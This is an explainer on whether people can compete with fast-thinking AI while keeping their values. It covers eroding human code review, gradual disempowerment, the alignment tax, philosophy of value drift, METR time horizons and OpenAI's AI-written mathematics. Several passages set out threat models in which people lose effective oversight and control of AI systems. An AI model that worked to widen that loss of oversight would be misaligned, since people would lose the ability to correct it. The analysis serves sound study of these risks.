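# Can humans keep pace with AI's intellectual progress without giving up their own values?

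## What is the problem of keeping pace with AI while keeping human values?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can already do some intellectual work, such as writing software, faster than people can check it. If AI systems come to think faster and better than people in most fields, then companies, armies, students looking for a first job and anyone else who has to compete will feel pressure to think as the AI does, to hand decisions over to it, or to drop whatever slows them down. The problem is whether people can stay competitive under that pressure without losing what they care about. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers each work on parts of it.

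An intellect arms race is a competition in which each side must keep improving its ability to think to avoid falling behind the other. The phrase is descriptive and has no settled theory behind it. A person's values are the things she cares about. Her final values are those she cares about for their own sake, perhaps honesty or her children's happiness. She cares about her instrumental values for what they bring, as most people care about money.

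### The dilemma in one company

Suppose two insurance companies use the same AI system to decide claims. At one, the managers insist on understanding every decision before it goes out. Its rival sends out the AI's decisions immediately. If the AI decides about as well as the managers do, the rival answers customers in minutes, employs fewer people and charges less. The managers can keep their rule and lose customers, or drop it and run a company whose decisions they no longer understand.

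How bad that is depends on why they had the rule. If they only wanted to catch mistakes, and the AI makes fewer mistakes than they do, the rule no longer helps and they lose nothing by dropping it. But they may believe that when they refuse a customer, they owe that customer a reason from a person who understands it. Then the rule expresses something they value for its own sake, and keeping it loses them business. The cost of a value is the competitive ground an agent loses by acting on it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect such costs across the economy. They think companies that keep strict human oversight would probably fall well behind companies that cede substantial control to AI, perhaps too far to compete.

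The nearest real example comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 for each engineer to produce twice as many pull requests with AI's help. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads and approves before it takes effect. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also commented less, leaving written comments on about 21% of changes by the end, down from about 39%.

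This is weaker evidence for the dilemma than it first looks, because the pressure came from an internal target and no rival was taking the company's customers. Reading less also did no visible harm, since the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, though He and colleagues caution that such measures miss some defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. Still, in less than a year, people came to read less as output grew faster than they could keep up with.

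Other organisations have deliberately chosen a side. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, lists "Code must not be reviewed by humans" among the team's rules at StrongDM, a security software company. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the rule treats human review as an obstacle when it had been a safeguard, and that it upends how society assigns responsibility for what software does. By contrast, the Debian project and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every change, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026).

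### Matching, understanding and directing

"Keeping pace" with AI can mean different things. A person might match an AI's output by producing as much work of similar quality in the same time. She might instead understand that output well enough to judge it. Or she might direct the AI by setting its aims, with the power to change them or stop the AI.

A programmer who carefully reads a change that an AI wrote in one minute has not matched the AI's speed but may still understand the change well. StrongDM's engineers neither match their AI agents nor read what the agents write, but they try to direct them. According to StrongDM, people focus on specifying what they want and correcting the system as a whole. People can also understand an AI's decision without being able to direct it. A clerk at the faster insurance company might read a full and accurate explanation of why the AI refused a claim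 but have no power to reverse the refusal.

Many developers seem to be moving from understanding code in detail towards directing the work. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered the relevant question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. According to the interviews, AI tools remove small errors, which frees reviewers to think about design, but the volume of AI-written code also forces them to focus on higher-level matters and leaves them less time to review those well. Developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty in keeping up.

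People look most certain to fall behind in the sense of matching, because machines can speed up and people mostly cannot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) asks readers to imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 if everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. That is roughly how a tenfold speed-up in technology would feel to people whose thinking stayed the same. The example also applies to directing, since choosing an aim well takes time. The paper quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, as writing that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

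So the three abilities are partly independent. Someone who directs an AI without understanding any of its work can set its goal, but she has to trust that the AI is pursuing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the extreme case for a whole society, in which people keep formal authority over AI systems after losing their effective influence. The paper counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people have also permanently lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. Delegation alone does not qualify, since people routinely hand over decisions while keeping the power to change the goals and the rules.

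### Labour, values and valued things

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* that people's values need not lose out just because people cannot match AI's output. He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. Suppose parents hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard supplies the labour, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents value. The children can be safe even if neither they nor their parents could fight off an intruder.

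These elements often coincide today, which makes the distinction easy to miss. A typical worker does the labour herself, her own values direct it, and much of what she values is her own and her family's welfare. Carlsmith thinks the labour will separate from the rest, because he expects AI to outcompete biological human labour at nearly everything in the long run unless competition is massively limited. He rejects the reply that people will always want human priests and poets, since the customers would need some other source of money to pay them. But he also describes a common hope in which each person has a highly capable AI that earns money for her and protects her in a world of other AIs, and she spends the resources on what she cares about. Human values would then still direct a great deal of work, even though human labour had become worthless.

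Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts that values separate so cleanly from the intelligence used to pursue them. The picture also assumes that people continue to direct that intelligence. A parent who hires a guard can usually tell whether he turned up and dismiss him if he didn't, but someone whose AI works far beyond her understanding may be unable to tell whether it did its job or to dismiss it if it didn't.

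### Three ways of losing values

People can change their own values to compete. The insurance managers might give up explanations reluctantly at first, and a few years later see no point in them. Carlsmith describes a pressure in this direction, where an agent that comes to want power or growth for its own sake may gain an edge over one that wants them only as means. This kind of loss is hard for the people concerned to notice, because they may be content with how they have changed. Some of these changes may even be improvements.

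People can also keep their values and lose influence to agents who have different ones. The managers still believe that customers deserve reasons, but their company fails, and the remaining insurers do not share that belief. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to analyse a version of this, in which AIs bargain with humans over a share of resources. Competition among AIs can raise the human share while the AIs need something that humans supply. Once that dependence ends, human cooperation is worth nothing to the AIs, however many there are, and what people receive depends on how much the AIs care about them. Prosperity can hide the loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks.

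Finally, people can delegate work to AI and find that the values guiding it are no longer theirs. In this version the managers keep their company and their beliefs, but an AI now writes the refusals and decides what counts as a good enough reason, and its priorities differ from theirs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that this could happen well before people compete directly with independent AI systems. Teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people who work alone, even if the teams' work expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed. Important economic and cultural work could then drift away from human values while a human is still nominally in charge of each piece of it. No one has to make an obvious mistake for this to happen, because each decision to delegate can be sensible on its own.

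A better-behaved AI would help most with the last of these, but it would do little for a company that goes bankrupt because it sticks to its principles.

### Alignment and what it costs

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to economies and states. In the security-guard example, alignment separates a guard who protects the children from one who sleeps or works for the burglars. An aligned system may be more expensive, arrive later or perform worse than an unaligned one, and the EA Forum calls this disadvantage the *alignment tax*. A similar entry by markovial and Dakara on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, describes the two extremes. With no tax, there is no reason to use an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment makes a system useless, so people must choose between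 an unaligned AI and no AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom both entries cite, distinguishes between persuading developers to accept the tax and finding techniques that reduce it.

Researchers can measure a tax of this kind. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) adjusted two small language models towards more helpful, honest and harmless answers and tested them with and without the adjustment. With it, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a truthfulness test rose from 54.3 to 61.1, while its score on school mathematics problems fell from 57.0 to 54.7, a tax of about two points. Qwen2.5 7B gained about five points in truthfulness, but its mathematics score fell from 82.2 to 65.5, a tax of nearly seventeen points. Both models are small and old by current standards, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the tax in leading systems.

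Even if researchers got the tax down to zero, the insurance managers would still be at a disadvantage. Suppose both companies had perfectly aligned AI, equally cheap and equally capable. The managers would want theirs to wait until a person understood each decision, while the rival's owners would not want to wait. Carlsmith distinguishes the disadvantage of having to point an AI at a set of values from the disadvantage that comes from the values themselves. His examples of the second include a refusal to lie or steal, a duty to protect frail human bodies, and a wish to reflect before acting. An agent with what he calls locust-like values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, would have none of these disadvantages. How far people could avoid them by copying their rivals' strategies is disputed.

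However, the disadvantage of keeping a value can change. If the law required every insurer to have a person explain each refusal, the managers' rule would not disadvantage their company against competitors under the same law.

Kulveit and colleagues give a different reason why aligning AI systems one at a time would not be enough. Economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, even if every AI in the country does what its owner asks.

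### From Butler's machines to the current debate

The worry is much older than computers. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the title *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and growing more subservient to them by the day. He called for the destruction of every machine, though it is hard to say with how much irony. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), an imaginary treatise argues that machines "serve that they may rule" and that a man who stops improving them "is left behind in the race of competition". The treatise presents a choice between much suffering now and gradual replacement later. Carlsmith traces the modern form of the concern largely to writers around the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues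 argued that people could lose influence without any sudden seizure of power by AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse listed new competitive pressures among the challenges of rapid AI progress, and Carlsmith asked whether good values could compete even if alignment were solved. Work in 2026 added measurements from companies, such as those of He and colleagues, and formal models of bargaining between humans and AIs. Butler had reasoned in his letter that machines would treat people kindly because they could not reproduce without human help. One of the 2026 models, in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines what happens to the bargain when AIs no longer need people.

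## When is a change in values a loss?

The insurance managers who stop seeing the point of explaining refusals have changed their values, but people do that all the time and are often right to. Value drift is the neutral term for a change over time in what a person, group or machine values. Anyone who says that competition with AI makes people lose their values needs a way to tell loss from growth.

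In one invented case, a historian cares about understanding why things happened and spends months on a single treaty. Her rivals work with AI and publish ten papers to her one, so she learns to skim and lets an AI read the archives. After ten years she prizes speed for its own sake and thinks her old slowness was vanity. In another invented case, an employer is prejudiced against people from a neighbouring region. He argues about it with an AI over several evenings, runs out of replies and gives up the prejudice. Most people would worry about the first change and welcome the second, but it is hard to find a principle that explains why.

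### Keeping present values

One could count every change in a person's final values as a loss, judged by the values they have now. This makes some sense, because the scholar at thirty has a reason to keep caring about understanding, since someone who no longer cares about it will not pursue it.

This principle also handles more of the employer's case than one might expect. If he turned applicants away only because he believed they stole, and the AI showed him that they steal no more than anyone else, he has corrected a mistake of fact and still wants honest staff. But if he also thought that these people's troubles mattered less than his neighbours', and the AI argued him out of that, a final value has changed. The principle counts the end of his contempt as a loss, just as it would count the end of the scholar's love of understanding.

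Carlsmith points out in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that people who fear what later generations will value can try to prevent terrible values without fixing today's particular values in place. They can leave room for moral progress that they would approve of on reflection.

### Approval on reflection

Reflective endorsement means approving of one's own values, or of a change in them, after informed and unmanipulated thought. Part of the idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. Course notes from Pomona College quote his example of an unwilling addict, who can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts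 on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

In her fifth year, the scholar may skim while wishing she didn't want to, much like the unwilling addict. The employer may have been ashamed of his contempt for years, in which case the AI helped him become what he already wanted to be. Carlsmith asks why a desire about another desire should win when the two conflict, since both are only desires.

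Frankfurt's distinction does not correct for ignorance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to do so in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this deeper want Fred's volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had matured further in each other's company and were closer to the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky proposed it as the aim for an extremely powerful AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement of the idea, reserves it for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI to a complicated target.

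Another of Yudkowsky's examples resembles the employer's case. Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he wants to because Steve hurts other people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The situation seems similar when a man believes in fairness but holds a prejudice that rests on resentment.

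Yudkowsky also asks how far the extrapolated wish is from the actual person. It could be anything from a wish Fred would readily agree with once someone explained it to one he would find incomprehensible. Yudkowsky trusts distant extrapolations less, and would more readily use them to block an action than to require one. He also did not want people to use extrapolation on their friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that.

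By this measure, the scholar's change looks bad. At thirty she could easily have grasped an offer of more papers in exchange for less understanding, and she would have refused it.

### Judging from the far side of a change

But at thirty she had never worked with AI, and may not have known what she was refusing. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person something she could not have learned otherwise and changes her core preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives parenthood as a standard example, and adds that you cannot learn from other people what having a child will be like for you.

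Ten years of work alongside a faster mind could be transformative too. If so, the scholar is not a satisfactory judge of the change either before or after it. At thirty she lacks the experience, and by forty she judges by values that those years produced, so her approval may be one more effect of the change. In Carlsmith's extreme version of the problem, someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make the victim regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

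1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) describes one response, which is that a person facing such a choice needs to know only whether she wants to discover who she will become. That may suit someone deciding whether to have a child, but it suits the scholar less well because she took up AI to keep her job, not out of curiosity about her future self.

The philosopher Agnes Callard doubts that people usually change their values by making a single decision and letting the transformation run by itself. According to *Aspiration*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of her book of the same name, she describes aspiration as a distinct activity with its own kind of reason, which she calls proleptic because a person acts on it before fully grasping it. For example, a student who already cares a little about classical music takes a music appreciation class to find out what is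 so good about it.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, starts from a puzzle. If a person's new values are continuous with her old ones, she has hardly changed, but if they are not, it is hard to see how she made the change herself. According to the abstract of *Proleptic Reasons*, learning to value something new cannot be analysed as satisfying values one already has. If so, extrapolating from a person's present desires, as Yudkowsky proposed, could miss some of the best changes in her life.

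The two cases do differ in aspiration. The employer who came back each evening to argue may have been trying to become fairer, without quite knowing what that would involve. The scholar was trying to keep up, and never tried to become someone who prizes speed.

### Where reflection ends

Even unlimited reflection with all the facts might not settle what someone values. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This other self shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny machines. It cannot explain the appeal, but insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. If a person's true values are whatever he would hold after idealised reflection, no further fact settles whether this other self has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

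The order of experiences may also matter. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists, and asks whether an altruist's ideal reflection should include reading it. The scholar might spend a year of reflection back in the archive, or in a laboratory where fast AI-assisted research keeps finding new treatments. Either year could leave her with a settled, well-informed view, and the two views could be opposite.

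Carlsmith allows that different routes of reflection might converge, or at least show patterns. For example, few of the possible versions of himself who had reflected would devote their lives to eating bricks. Reflection could then settle the clear cases but not the close ones, and the scholar's case may be close.

### How the change came about

How a person's values changed may matter more than what anyone thinks of the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or distorting outside forces. By this standard, the employer's change is his own if the AI gave him evidence and arguments he could check, but not if it flattered him until he gave in.

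One sign of manipulation is that the method would have worked for any conclusion. If an orator talks an employer into a prejudice but could as easily have talked him into the opposite one, the employer has gained no insight. But people also come to love their home town through a process that would have made them love any other town they grew up in, and few of them think this makes their love defective.

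The scholar's history is harder to judge. Nobody deceived her, but universities and funders rewarded speed, and over ten years those rewards shaped what she cared about. If such rewards distort values, so does much of ordinary education and training. If they don't, her change passes as easily as the employer's. Whoever decides which influences distort will draw on their own values to do it. A bad process can also have a good result. If the AI had rid the employer of his prejudice with a moving but false story, he could complain about the lie, but he would have little reason to want the prejudice back.

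### A standard that does not depend on approval

Some philosophers hold that certain changes in values are improvements regardless of who approves of them. Carlsmith describes a traditional hope that Aristotle, who defended slavery, would have come to support abolition on reflection if someone had explained why slavery is wrong. If these philosophers are right, abolition was an improvement even if no explanation would have moved him, and the employer's change is an improvement for the same reason. Whether the scholar's change is an improvement depends on whether understanding is good in itself, and on how much it matters compared with faster results.

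It is hard to find out what the standard is. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped people's moral beliefs to help them reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true, so people have less reason to trust them. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, write that such arguments support drastic revisions to human values. They suggest testing AI systems with these arguments, since a system that became unaligned in response would probably be open to other failures of alignment. An AI looking for objective values might follow such an argument much further than people would, and there would be no agreed way to show that it had gone wrong.

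### Hanson on drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear about AI's values is fear of the future in general. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that human cultures are very malleable, that they have changed over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, people would soon have descendants with very different values even without AI.

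People disagree about how deeply human values have changed in the past. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz presents an exchange where Hanson's opponent suggests that instrumental values change a great deal while a core, such as wanting to be happy, hardly changes. Hanson replies that the ancients cared little about happiness by modern standards. Carlsmith suspects that the ancient Greeks would be less horrified by present-day values than Hanson thinks, if they could reflect on them.

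Hanson does not welcome all drift. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver corrects its course quickly enough. Selection pressure corrects cultures by making some spread or persist more than others. Three hundred years ago, war, famine and disease often tested the world's hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and neighbours soon replaced any that drifted into habits that no longer worked. Today, he argues, a single elite culture dominates the world, activists change it quickly for reasons that have little to do with survival, and peace and wealth keep almost every culture alive. Values can therefore drift in maladaptive directions, and he thinks falling fertility is the most plausible example. If current trends continue, he expects population and the economy to peak and decline until fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish dominate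 the world in a few centuries. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic critique, accepts that the culture is maladapted but doubts the predicted collapse, partly because innovation depends on more than population and because machines may make up for missing people.

Hanson's answer to people who do not mind holding maladaptive values is that maladaptive lineages disappear and then achieve nothing. That is a good reason to want one's values to survive, but it does not make the surviving values good. He says that reviving poverty, war and disease might help to restore selection, but would do severe harm. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he also expects people in a poorer, less innovative future to discard truth-seeking, which he holds sacred. A taste for speed is adaptive in the scholar's profession, which may explain why it spreads but does not make it better than a taste for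 understanding.

Hanson also reminds readers that they are glad the Greeks did not stop later values from changing. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad of the process that produced their values. If people accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would be glad of the accident too. He would rather ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad of how values changed. If Hanson is right that they would still be horrified, their example is no reason to welcome drift.

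### A working test

A workable test for the effects of an intellect arms race is to count a change in values as a loss if competitive pressure caused it and the people concerned would not endorse it on informed reflection. The first condition excludes changes unrelated to the race. The second allows for growth under pressure. For example, a shopkeeper might become patient because rude shopkeepers lose customers, and be glad of the change.

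Being content at forty does not mean that the scholar endorses the change. To endorse it, she would have to weigh what she gave up, knowing both ways of working, and allow for the chance that her career has shaped her approval. If she still preferred speed, her change would not be a loss by this test. She never set out to change, and at thirty she would probably have refused to, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that she would not prefer speed. The employer's change is not a loss, because no competitor forced it on him.

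Some people will dislike this test. A traditionalist may regard any departure from his community's values as a loss, even if every member would approve of it after long thought. Someone who thinks manipulation is the real harm will object that, under this test, the employer's change is not a loss even if the AI tricked him, as long as competition played no part. Hanson has nearly the opposite complaint, since he worries about values that drift because competition is too weak.

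Perhaps the strongest objection to the test is that it can count moral progress as a loss. Suppose the employer dropped his prejudice only because rivals were hiring the able people he turned away, and he would never approve of the change, however long he reflected. The test counts that change as a loss, but people who believe in objective values would call it progress. The test also doesn't settle the scholar's case if a year in the archive and a year in the laboratory would leave her with opposite views.

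## How far can people keep up with AI's intellectual work?

The historian learned to skim because her rivals published ten papers for each of hers. Nobody has measured a gap like that among real historians, but for programming, AI research and mathematics there are now figures on how much work AI systems produce, how often it is right and how much of it people read.

### Matching the output

The most quoted measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes. AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour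 horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In January METR (2026) estimated that these horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, roughly a sevenfold increase each year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses METR's data file and gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. The margin of error on the second figure runs from 5 to 60 hours, and METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

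The trend is better established than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without assuming that METR knows exactly how long each task takes a person, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But if the recorded human times were all wrong by as much as individual testers differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty, while beyond thirty minutes the difficulty climbs steadily. Raising the horizon from half an hour to five hours is therefore a much bigger improvement than raising it from three minutes to thirty, although both are tenfold increases.

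METR's original tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR compares the agents with a new hire rather than with someone who knows the project. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding right answers. This is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

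AI companies' internal records show agents doing less than the tests suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

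If an agent succeeds only half the time, someone still has to check which results are right. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam therefore looks at how long a task can be if the agent is to succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Experts who know a project may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers did, which would explain only part of the gap.

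Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October examining the company's data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR credits AI with roughly 80% of the speed-up and that researchers use the models mainly as assistants.

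Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be unaided. METR gave those polls very little weight, partly because making employees faster does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

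*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that people are still ahead of AI at some work. It gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' own authors, who graded the results, rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and the people who wrote them had probably spent more than six days. But the result matches the pattern in METR's newer tasks, where agents do well at work a computer can score and badly at work that needs a judge.

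### Understanding the results

A computer can score most mathematical work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by a model it had not released. They fall into 372 families of related results, drawn from roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

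If a mathematician needs 40 hours to referee one manuscript, all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. If 40 hours were enough for each of the 372 families of results, the total would be 14,880 hours, or a little over eight person-years. The model's thinking for those families totals about 1,100 hours. A hundred referees could finish all 722 manuscripts in two months, but few people may know any one of these problems well enough to referee it, and they have other work. OpenAI announced three more major results on 26 October.

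Computers can do part of the refereeing. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. People have to check the rest, and the first corrections came quickly. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen more. OpenAI says it found the problems in its own audit, and a company representative said about half of the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

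The share of results with a Lean proof was still about 42% at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results that no computer has checked.

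Even a valid Lean proof needs a human reader, because Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's results. In an earlier case, in September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. If so, the mathematicians who worked through the paper were studying a different argument from the one the computer had checked.

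Checking the formal statement is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, so Lean could make 16 person-years of refereeing unnecessary. But nobody would learn from a Lean check why a theorem is true. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

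How much a proof's readability matters depends on what the proof is for. Someone who only needs to know that a formula is safe to use loses nothing if the proof is unreadable, provided the Lean statement is the right one. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. But mathematicians also read proofs for techniques they can use elsewhere, and many value understanding for its own sake, so they would consider a problem only partly solved if nobody could explain the certified theorem.

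Some of the people best placed to understand AI results now spend their time explaining them. One of the October announcements was a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are in the group examining the claim. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the group insists that taking part does not certify the result, and it asks how the profession should credit people who check and explain AI findings.

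Human readers also notice things that a proof checker is not built to detect. According to Scientific American, experts who went through a nearly 250-page paper of OpenAI's results in August found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Directing the work

A person can direct work she could not have done herself, as long as she notices when it goes wrong and has time to step in. That time was running short at the software company that He and colleagues followed, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, output per developer had reached 2.09 times its earlier level, and AI was writing about 90% of the changes. AI does not account for the whole increase. In the study's main estimate, a developer's own use of AI is associated with 1.46 times the output.

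Because the company also had more developers, the total number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The changes also got longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and to have approved the extra changes without it.

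Open-source projects show a similar but less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

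Reviewers seem to find AI-written code harder to review than code written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person together with an AI closed without any explicit review. Developers with little stake in a project got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did, even though outsiders know the code least well.

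Directing also means deciding what to work on, and people still mostly do that. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI set the aims and use agents to pursue them. But each person now directs a great deal of work. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. In mathematics, AI may be starting to choose the questions too. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspect the model came up with them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

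### Learning from stronger machines

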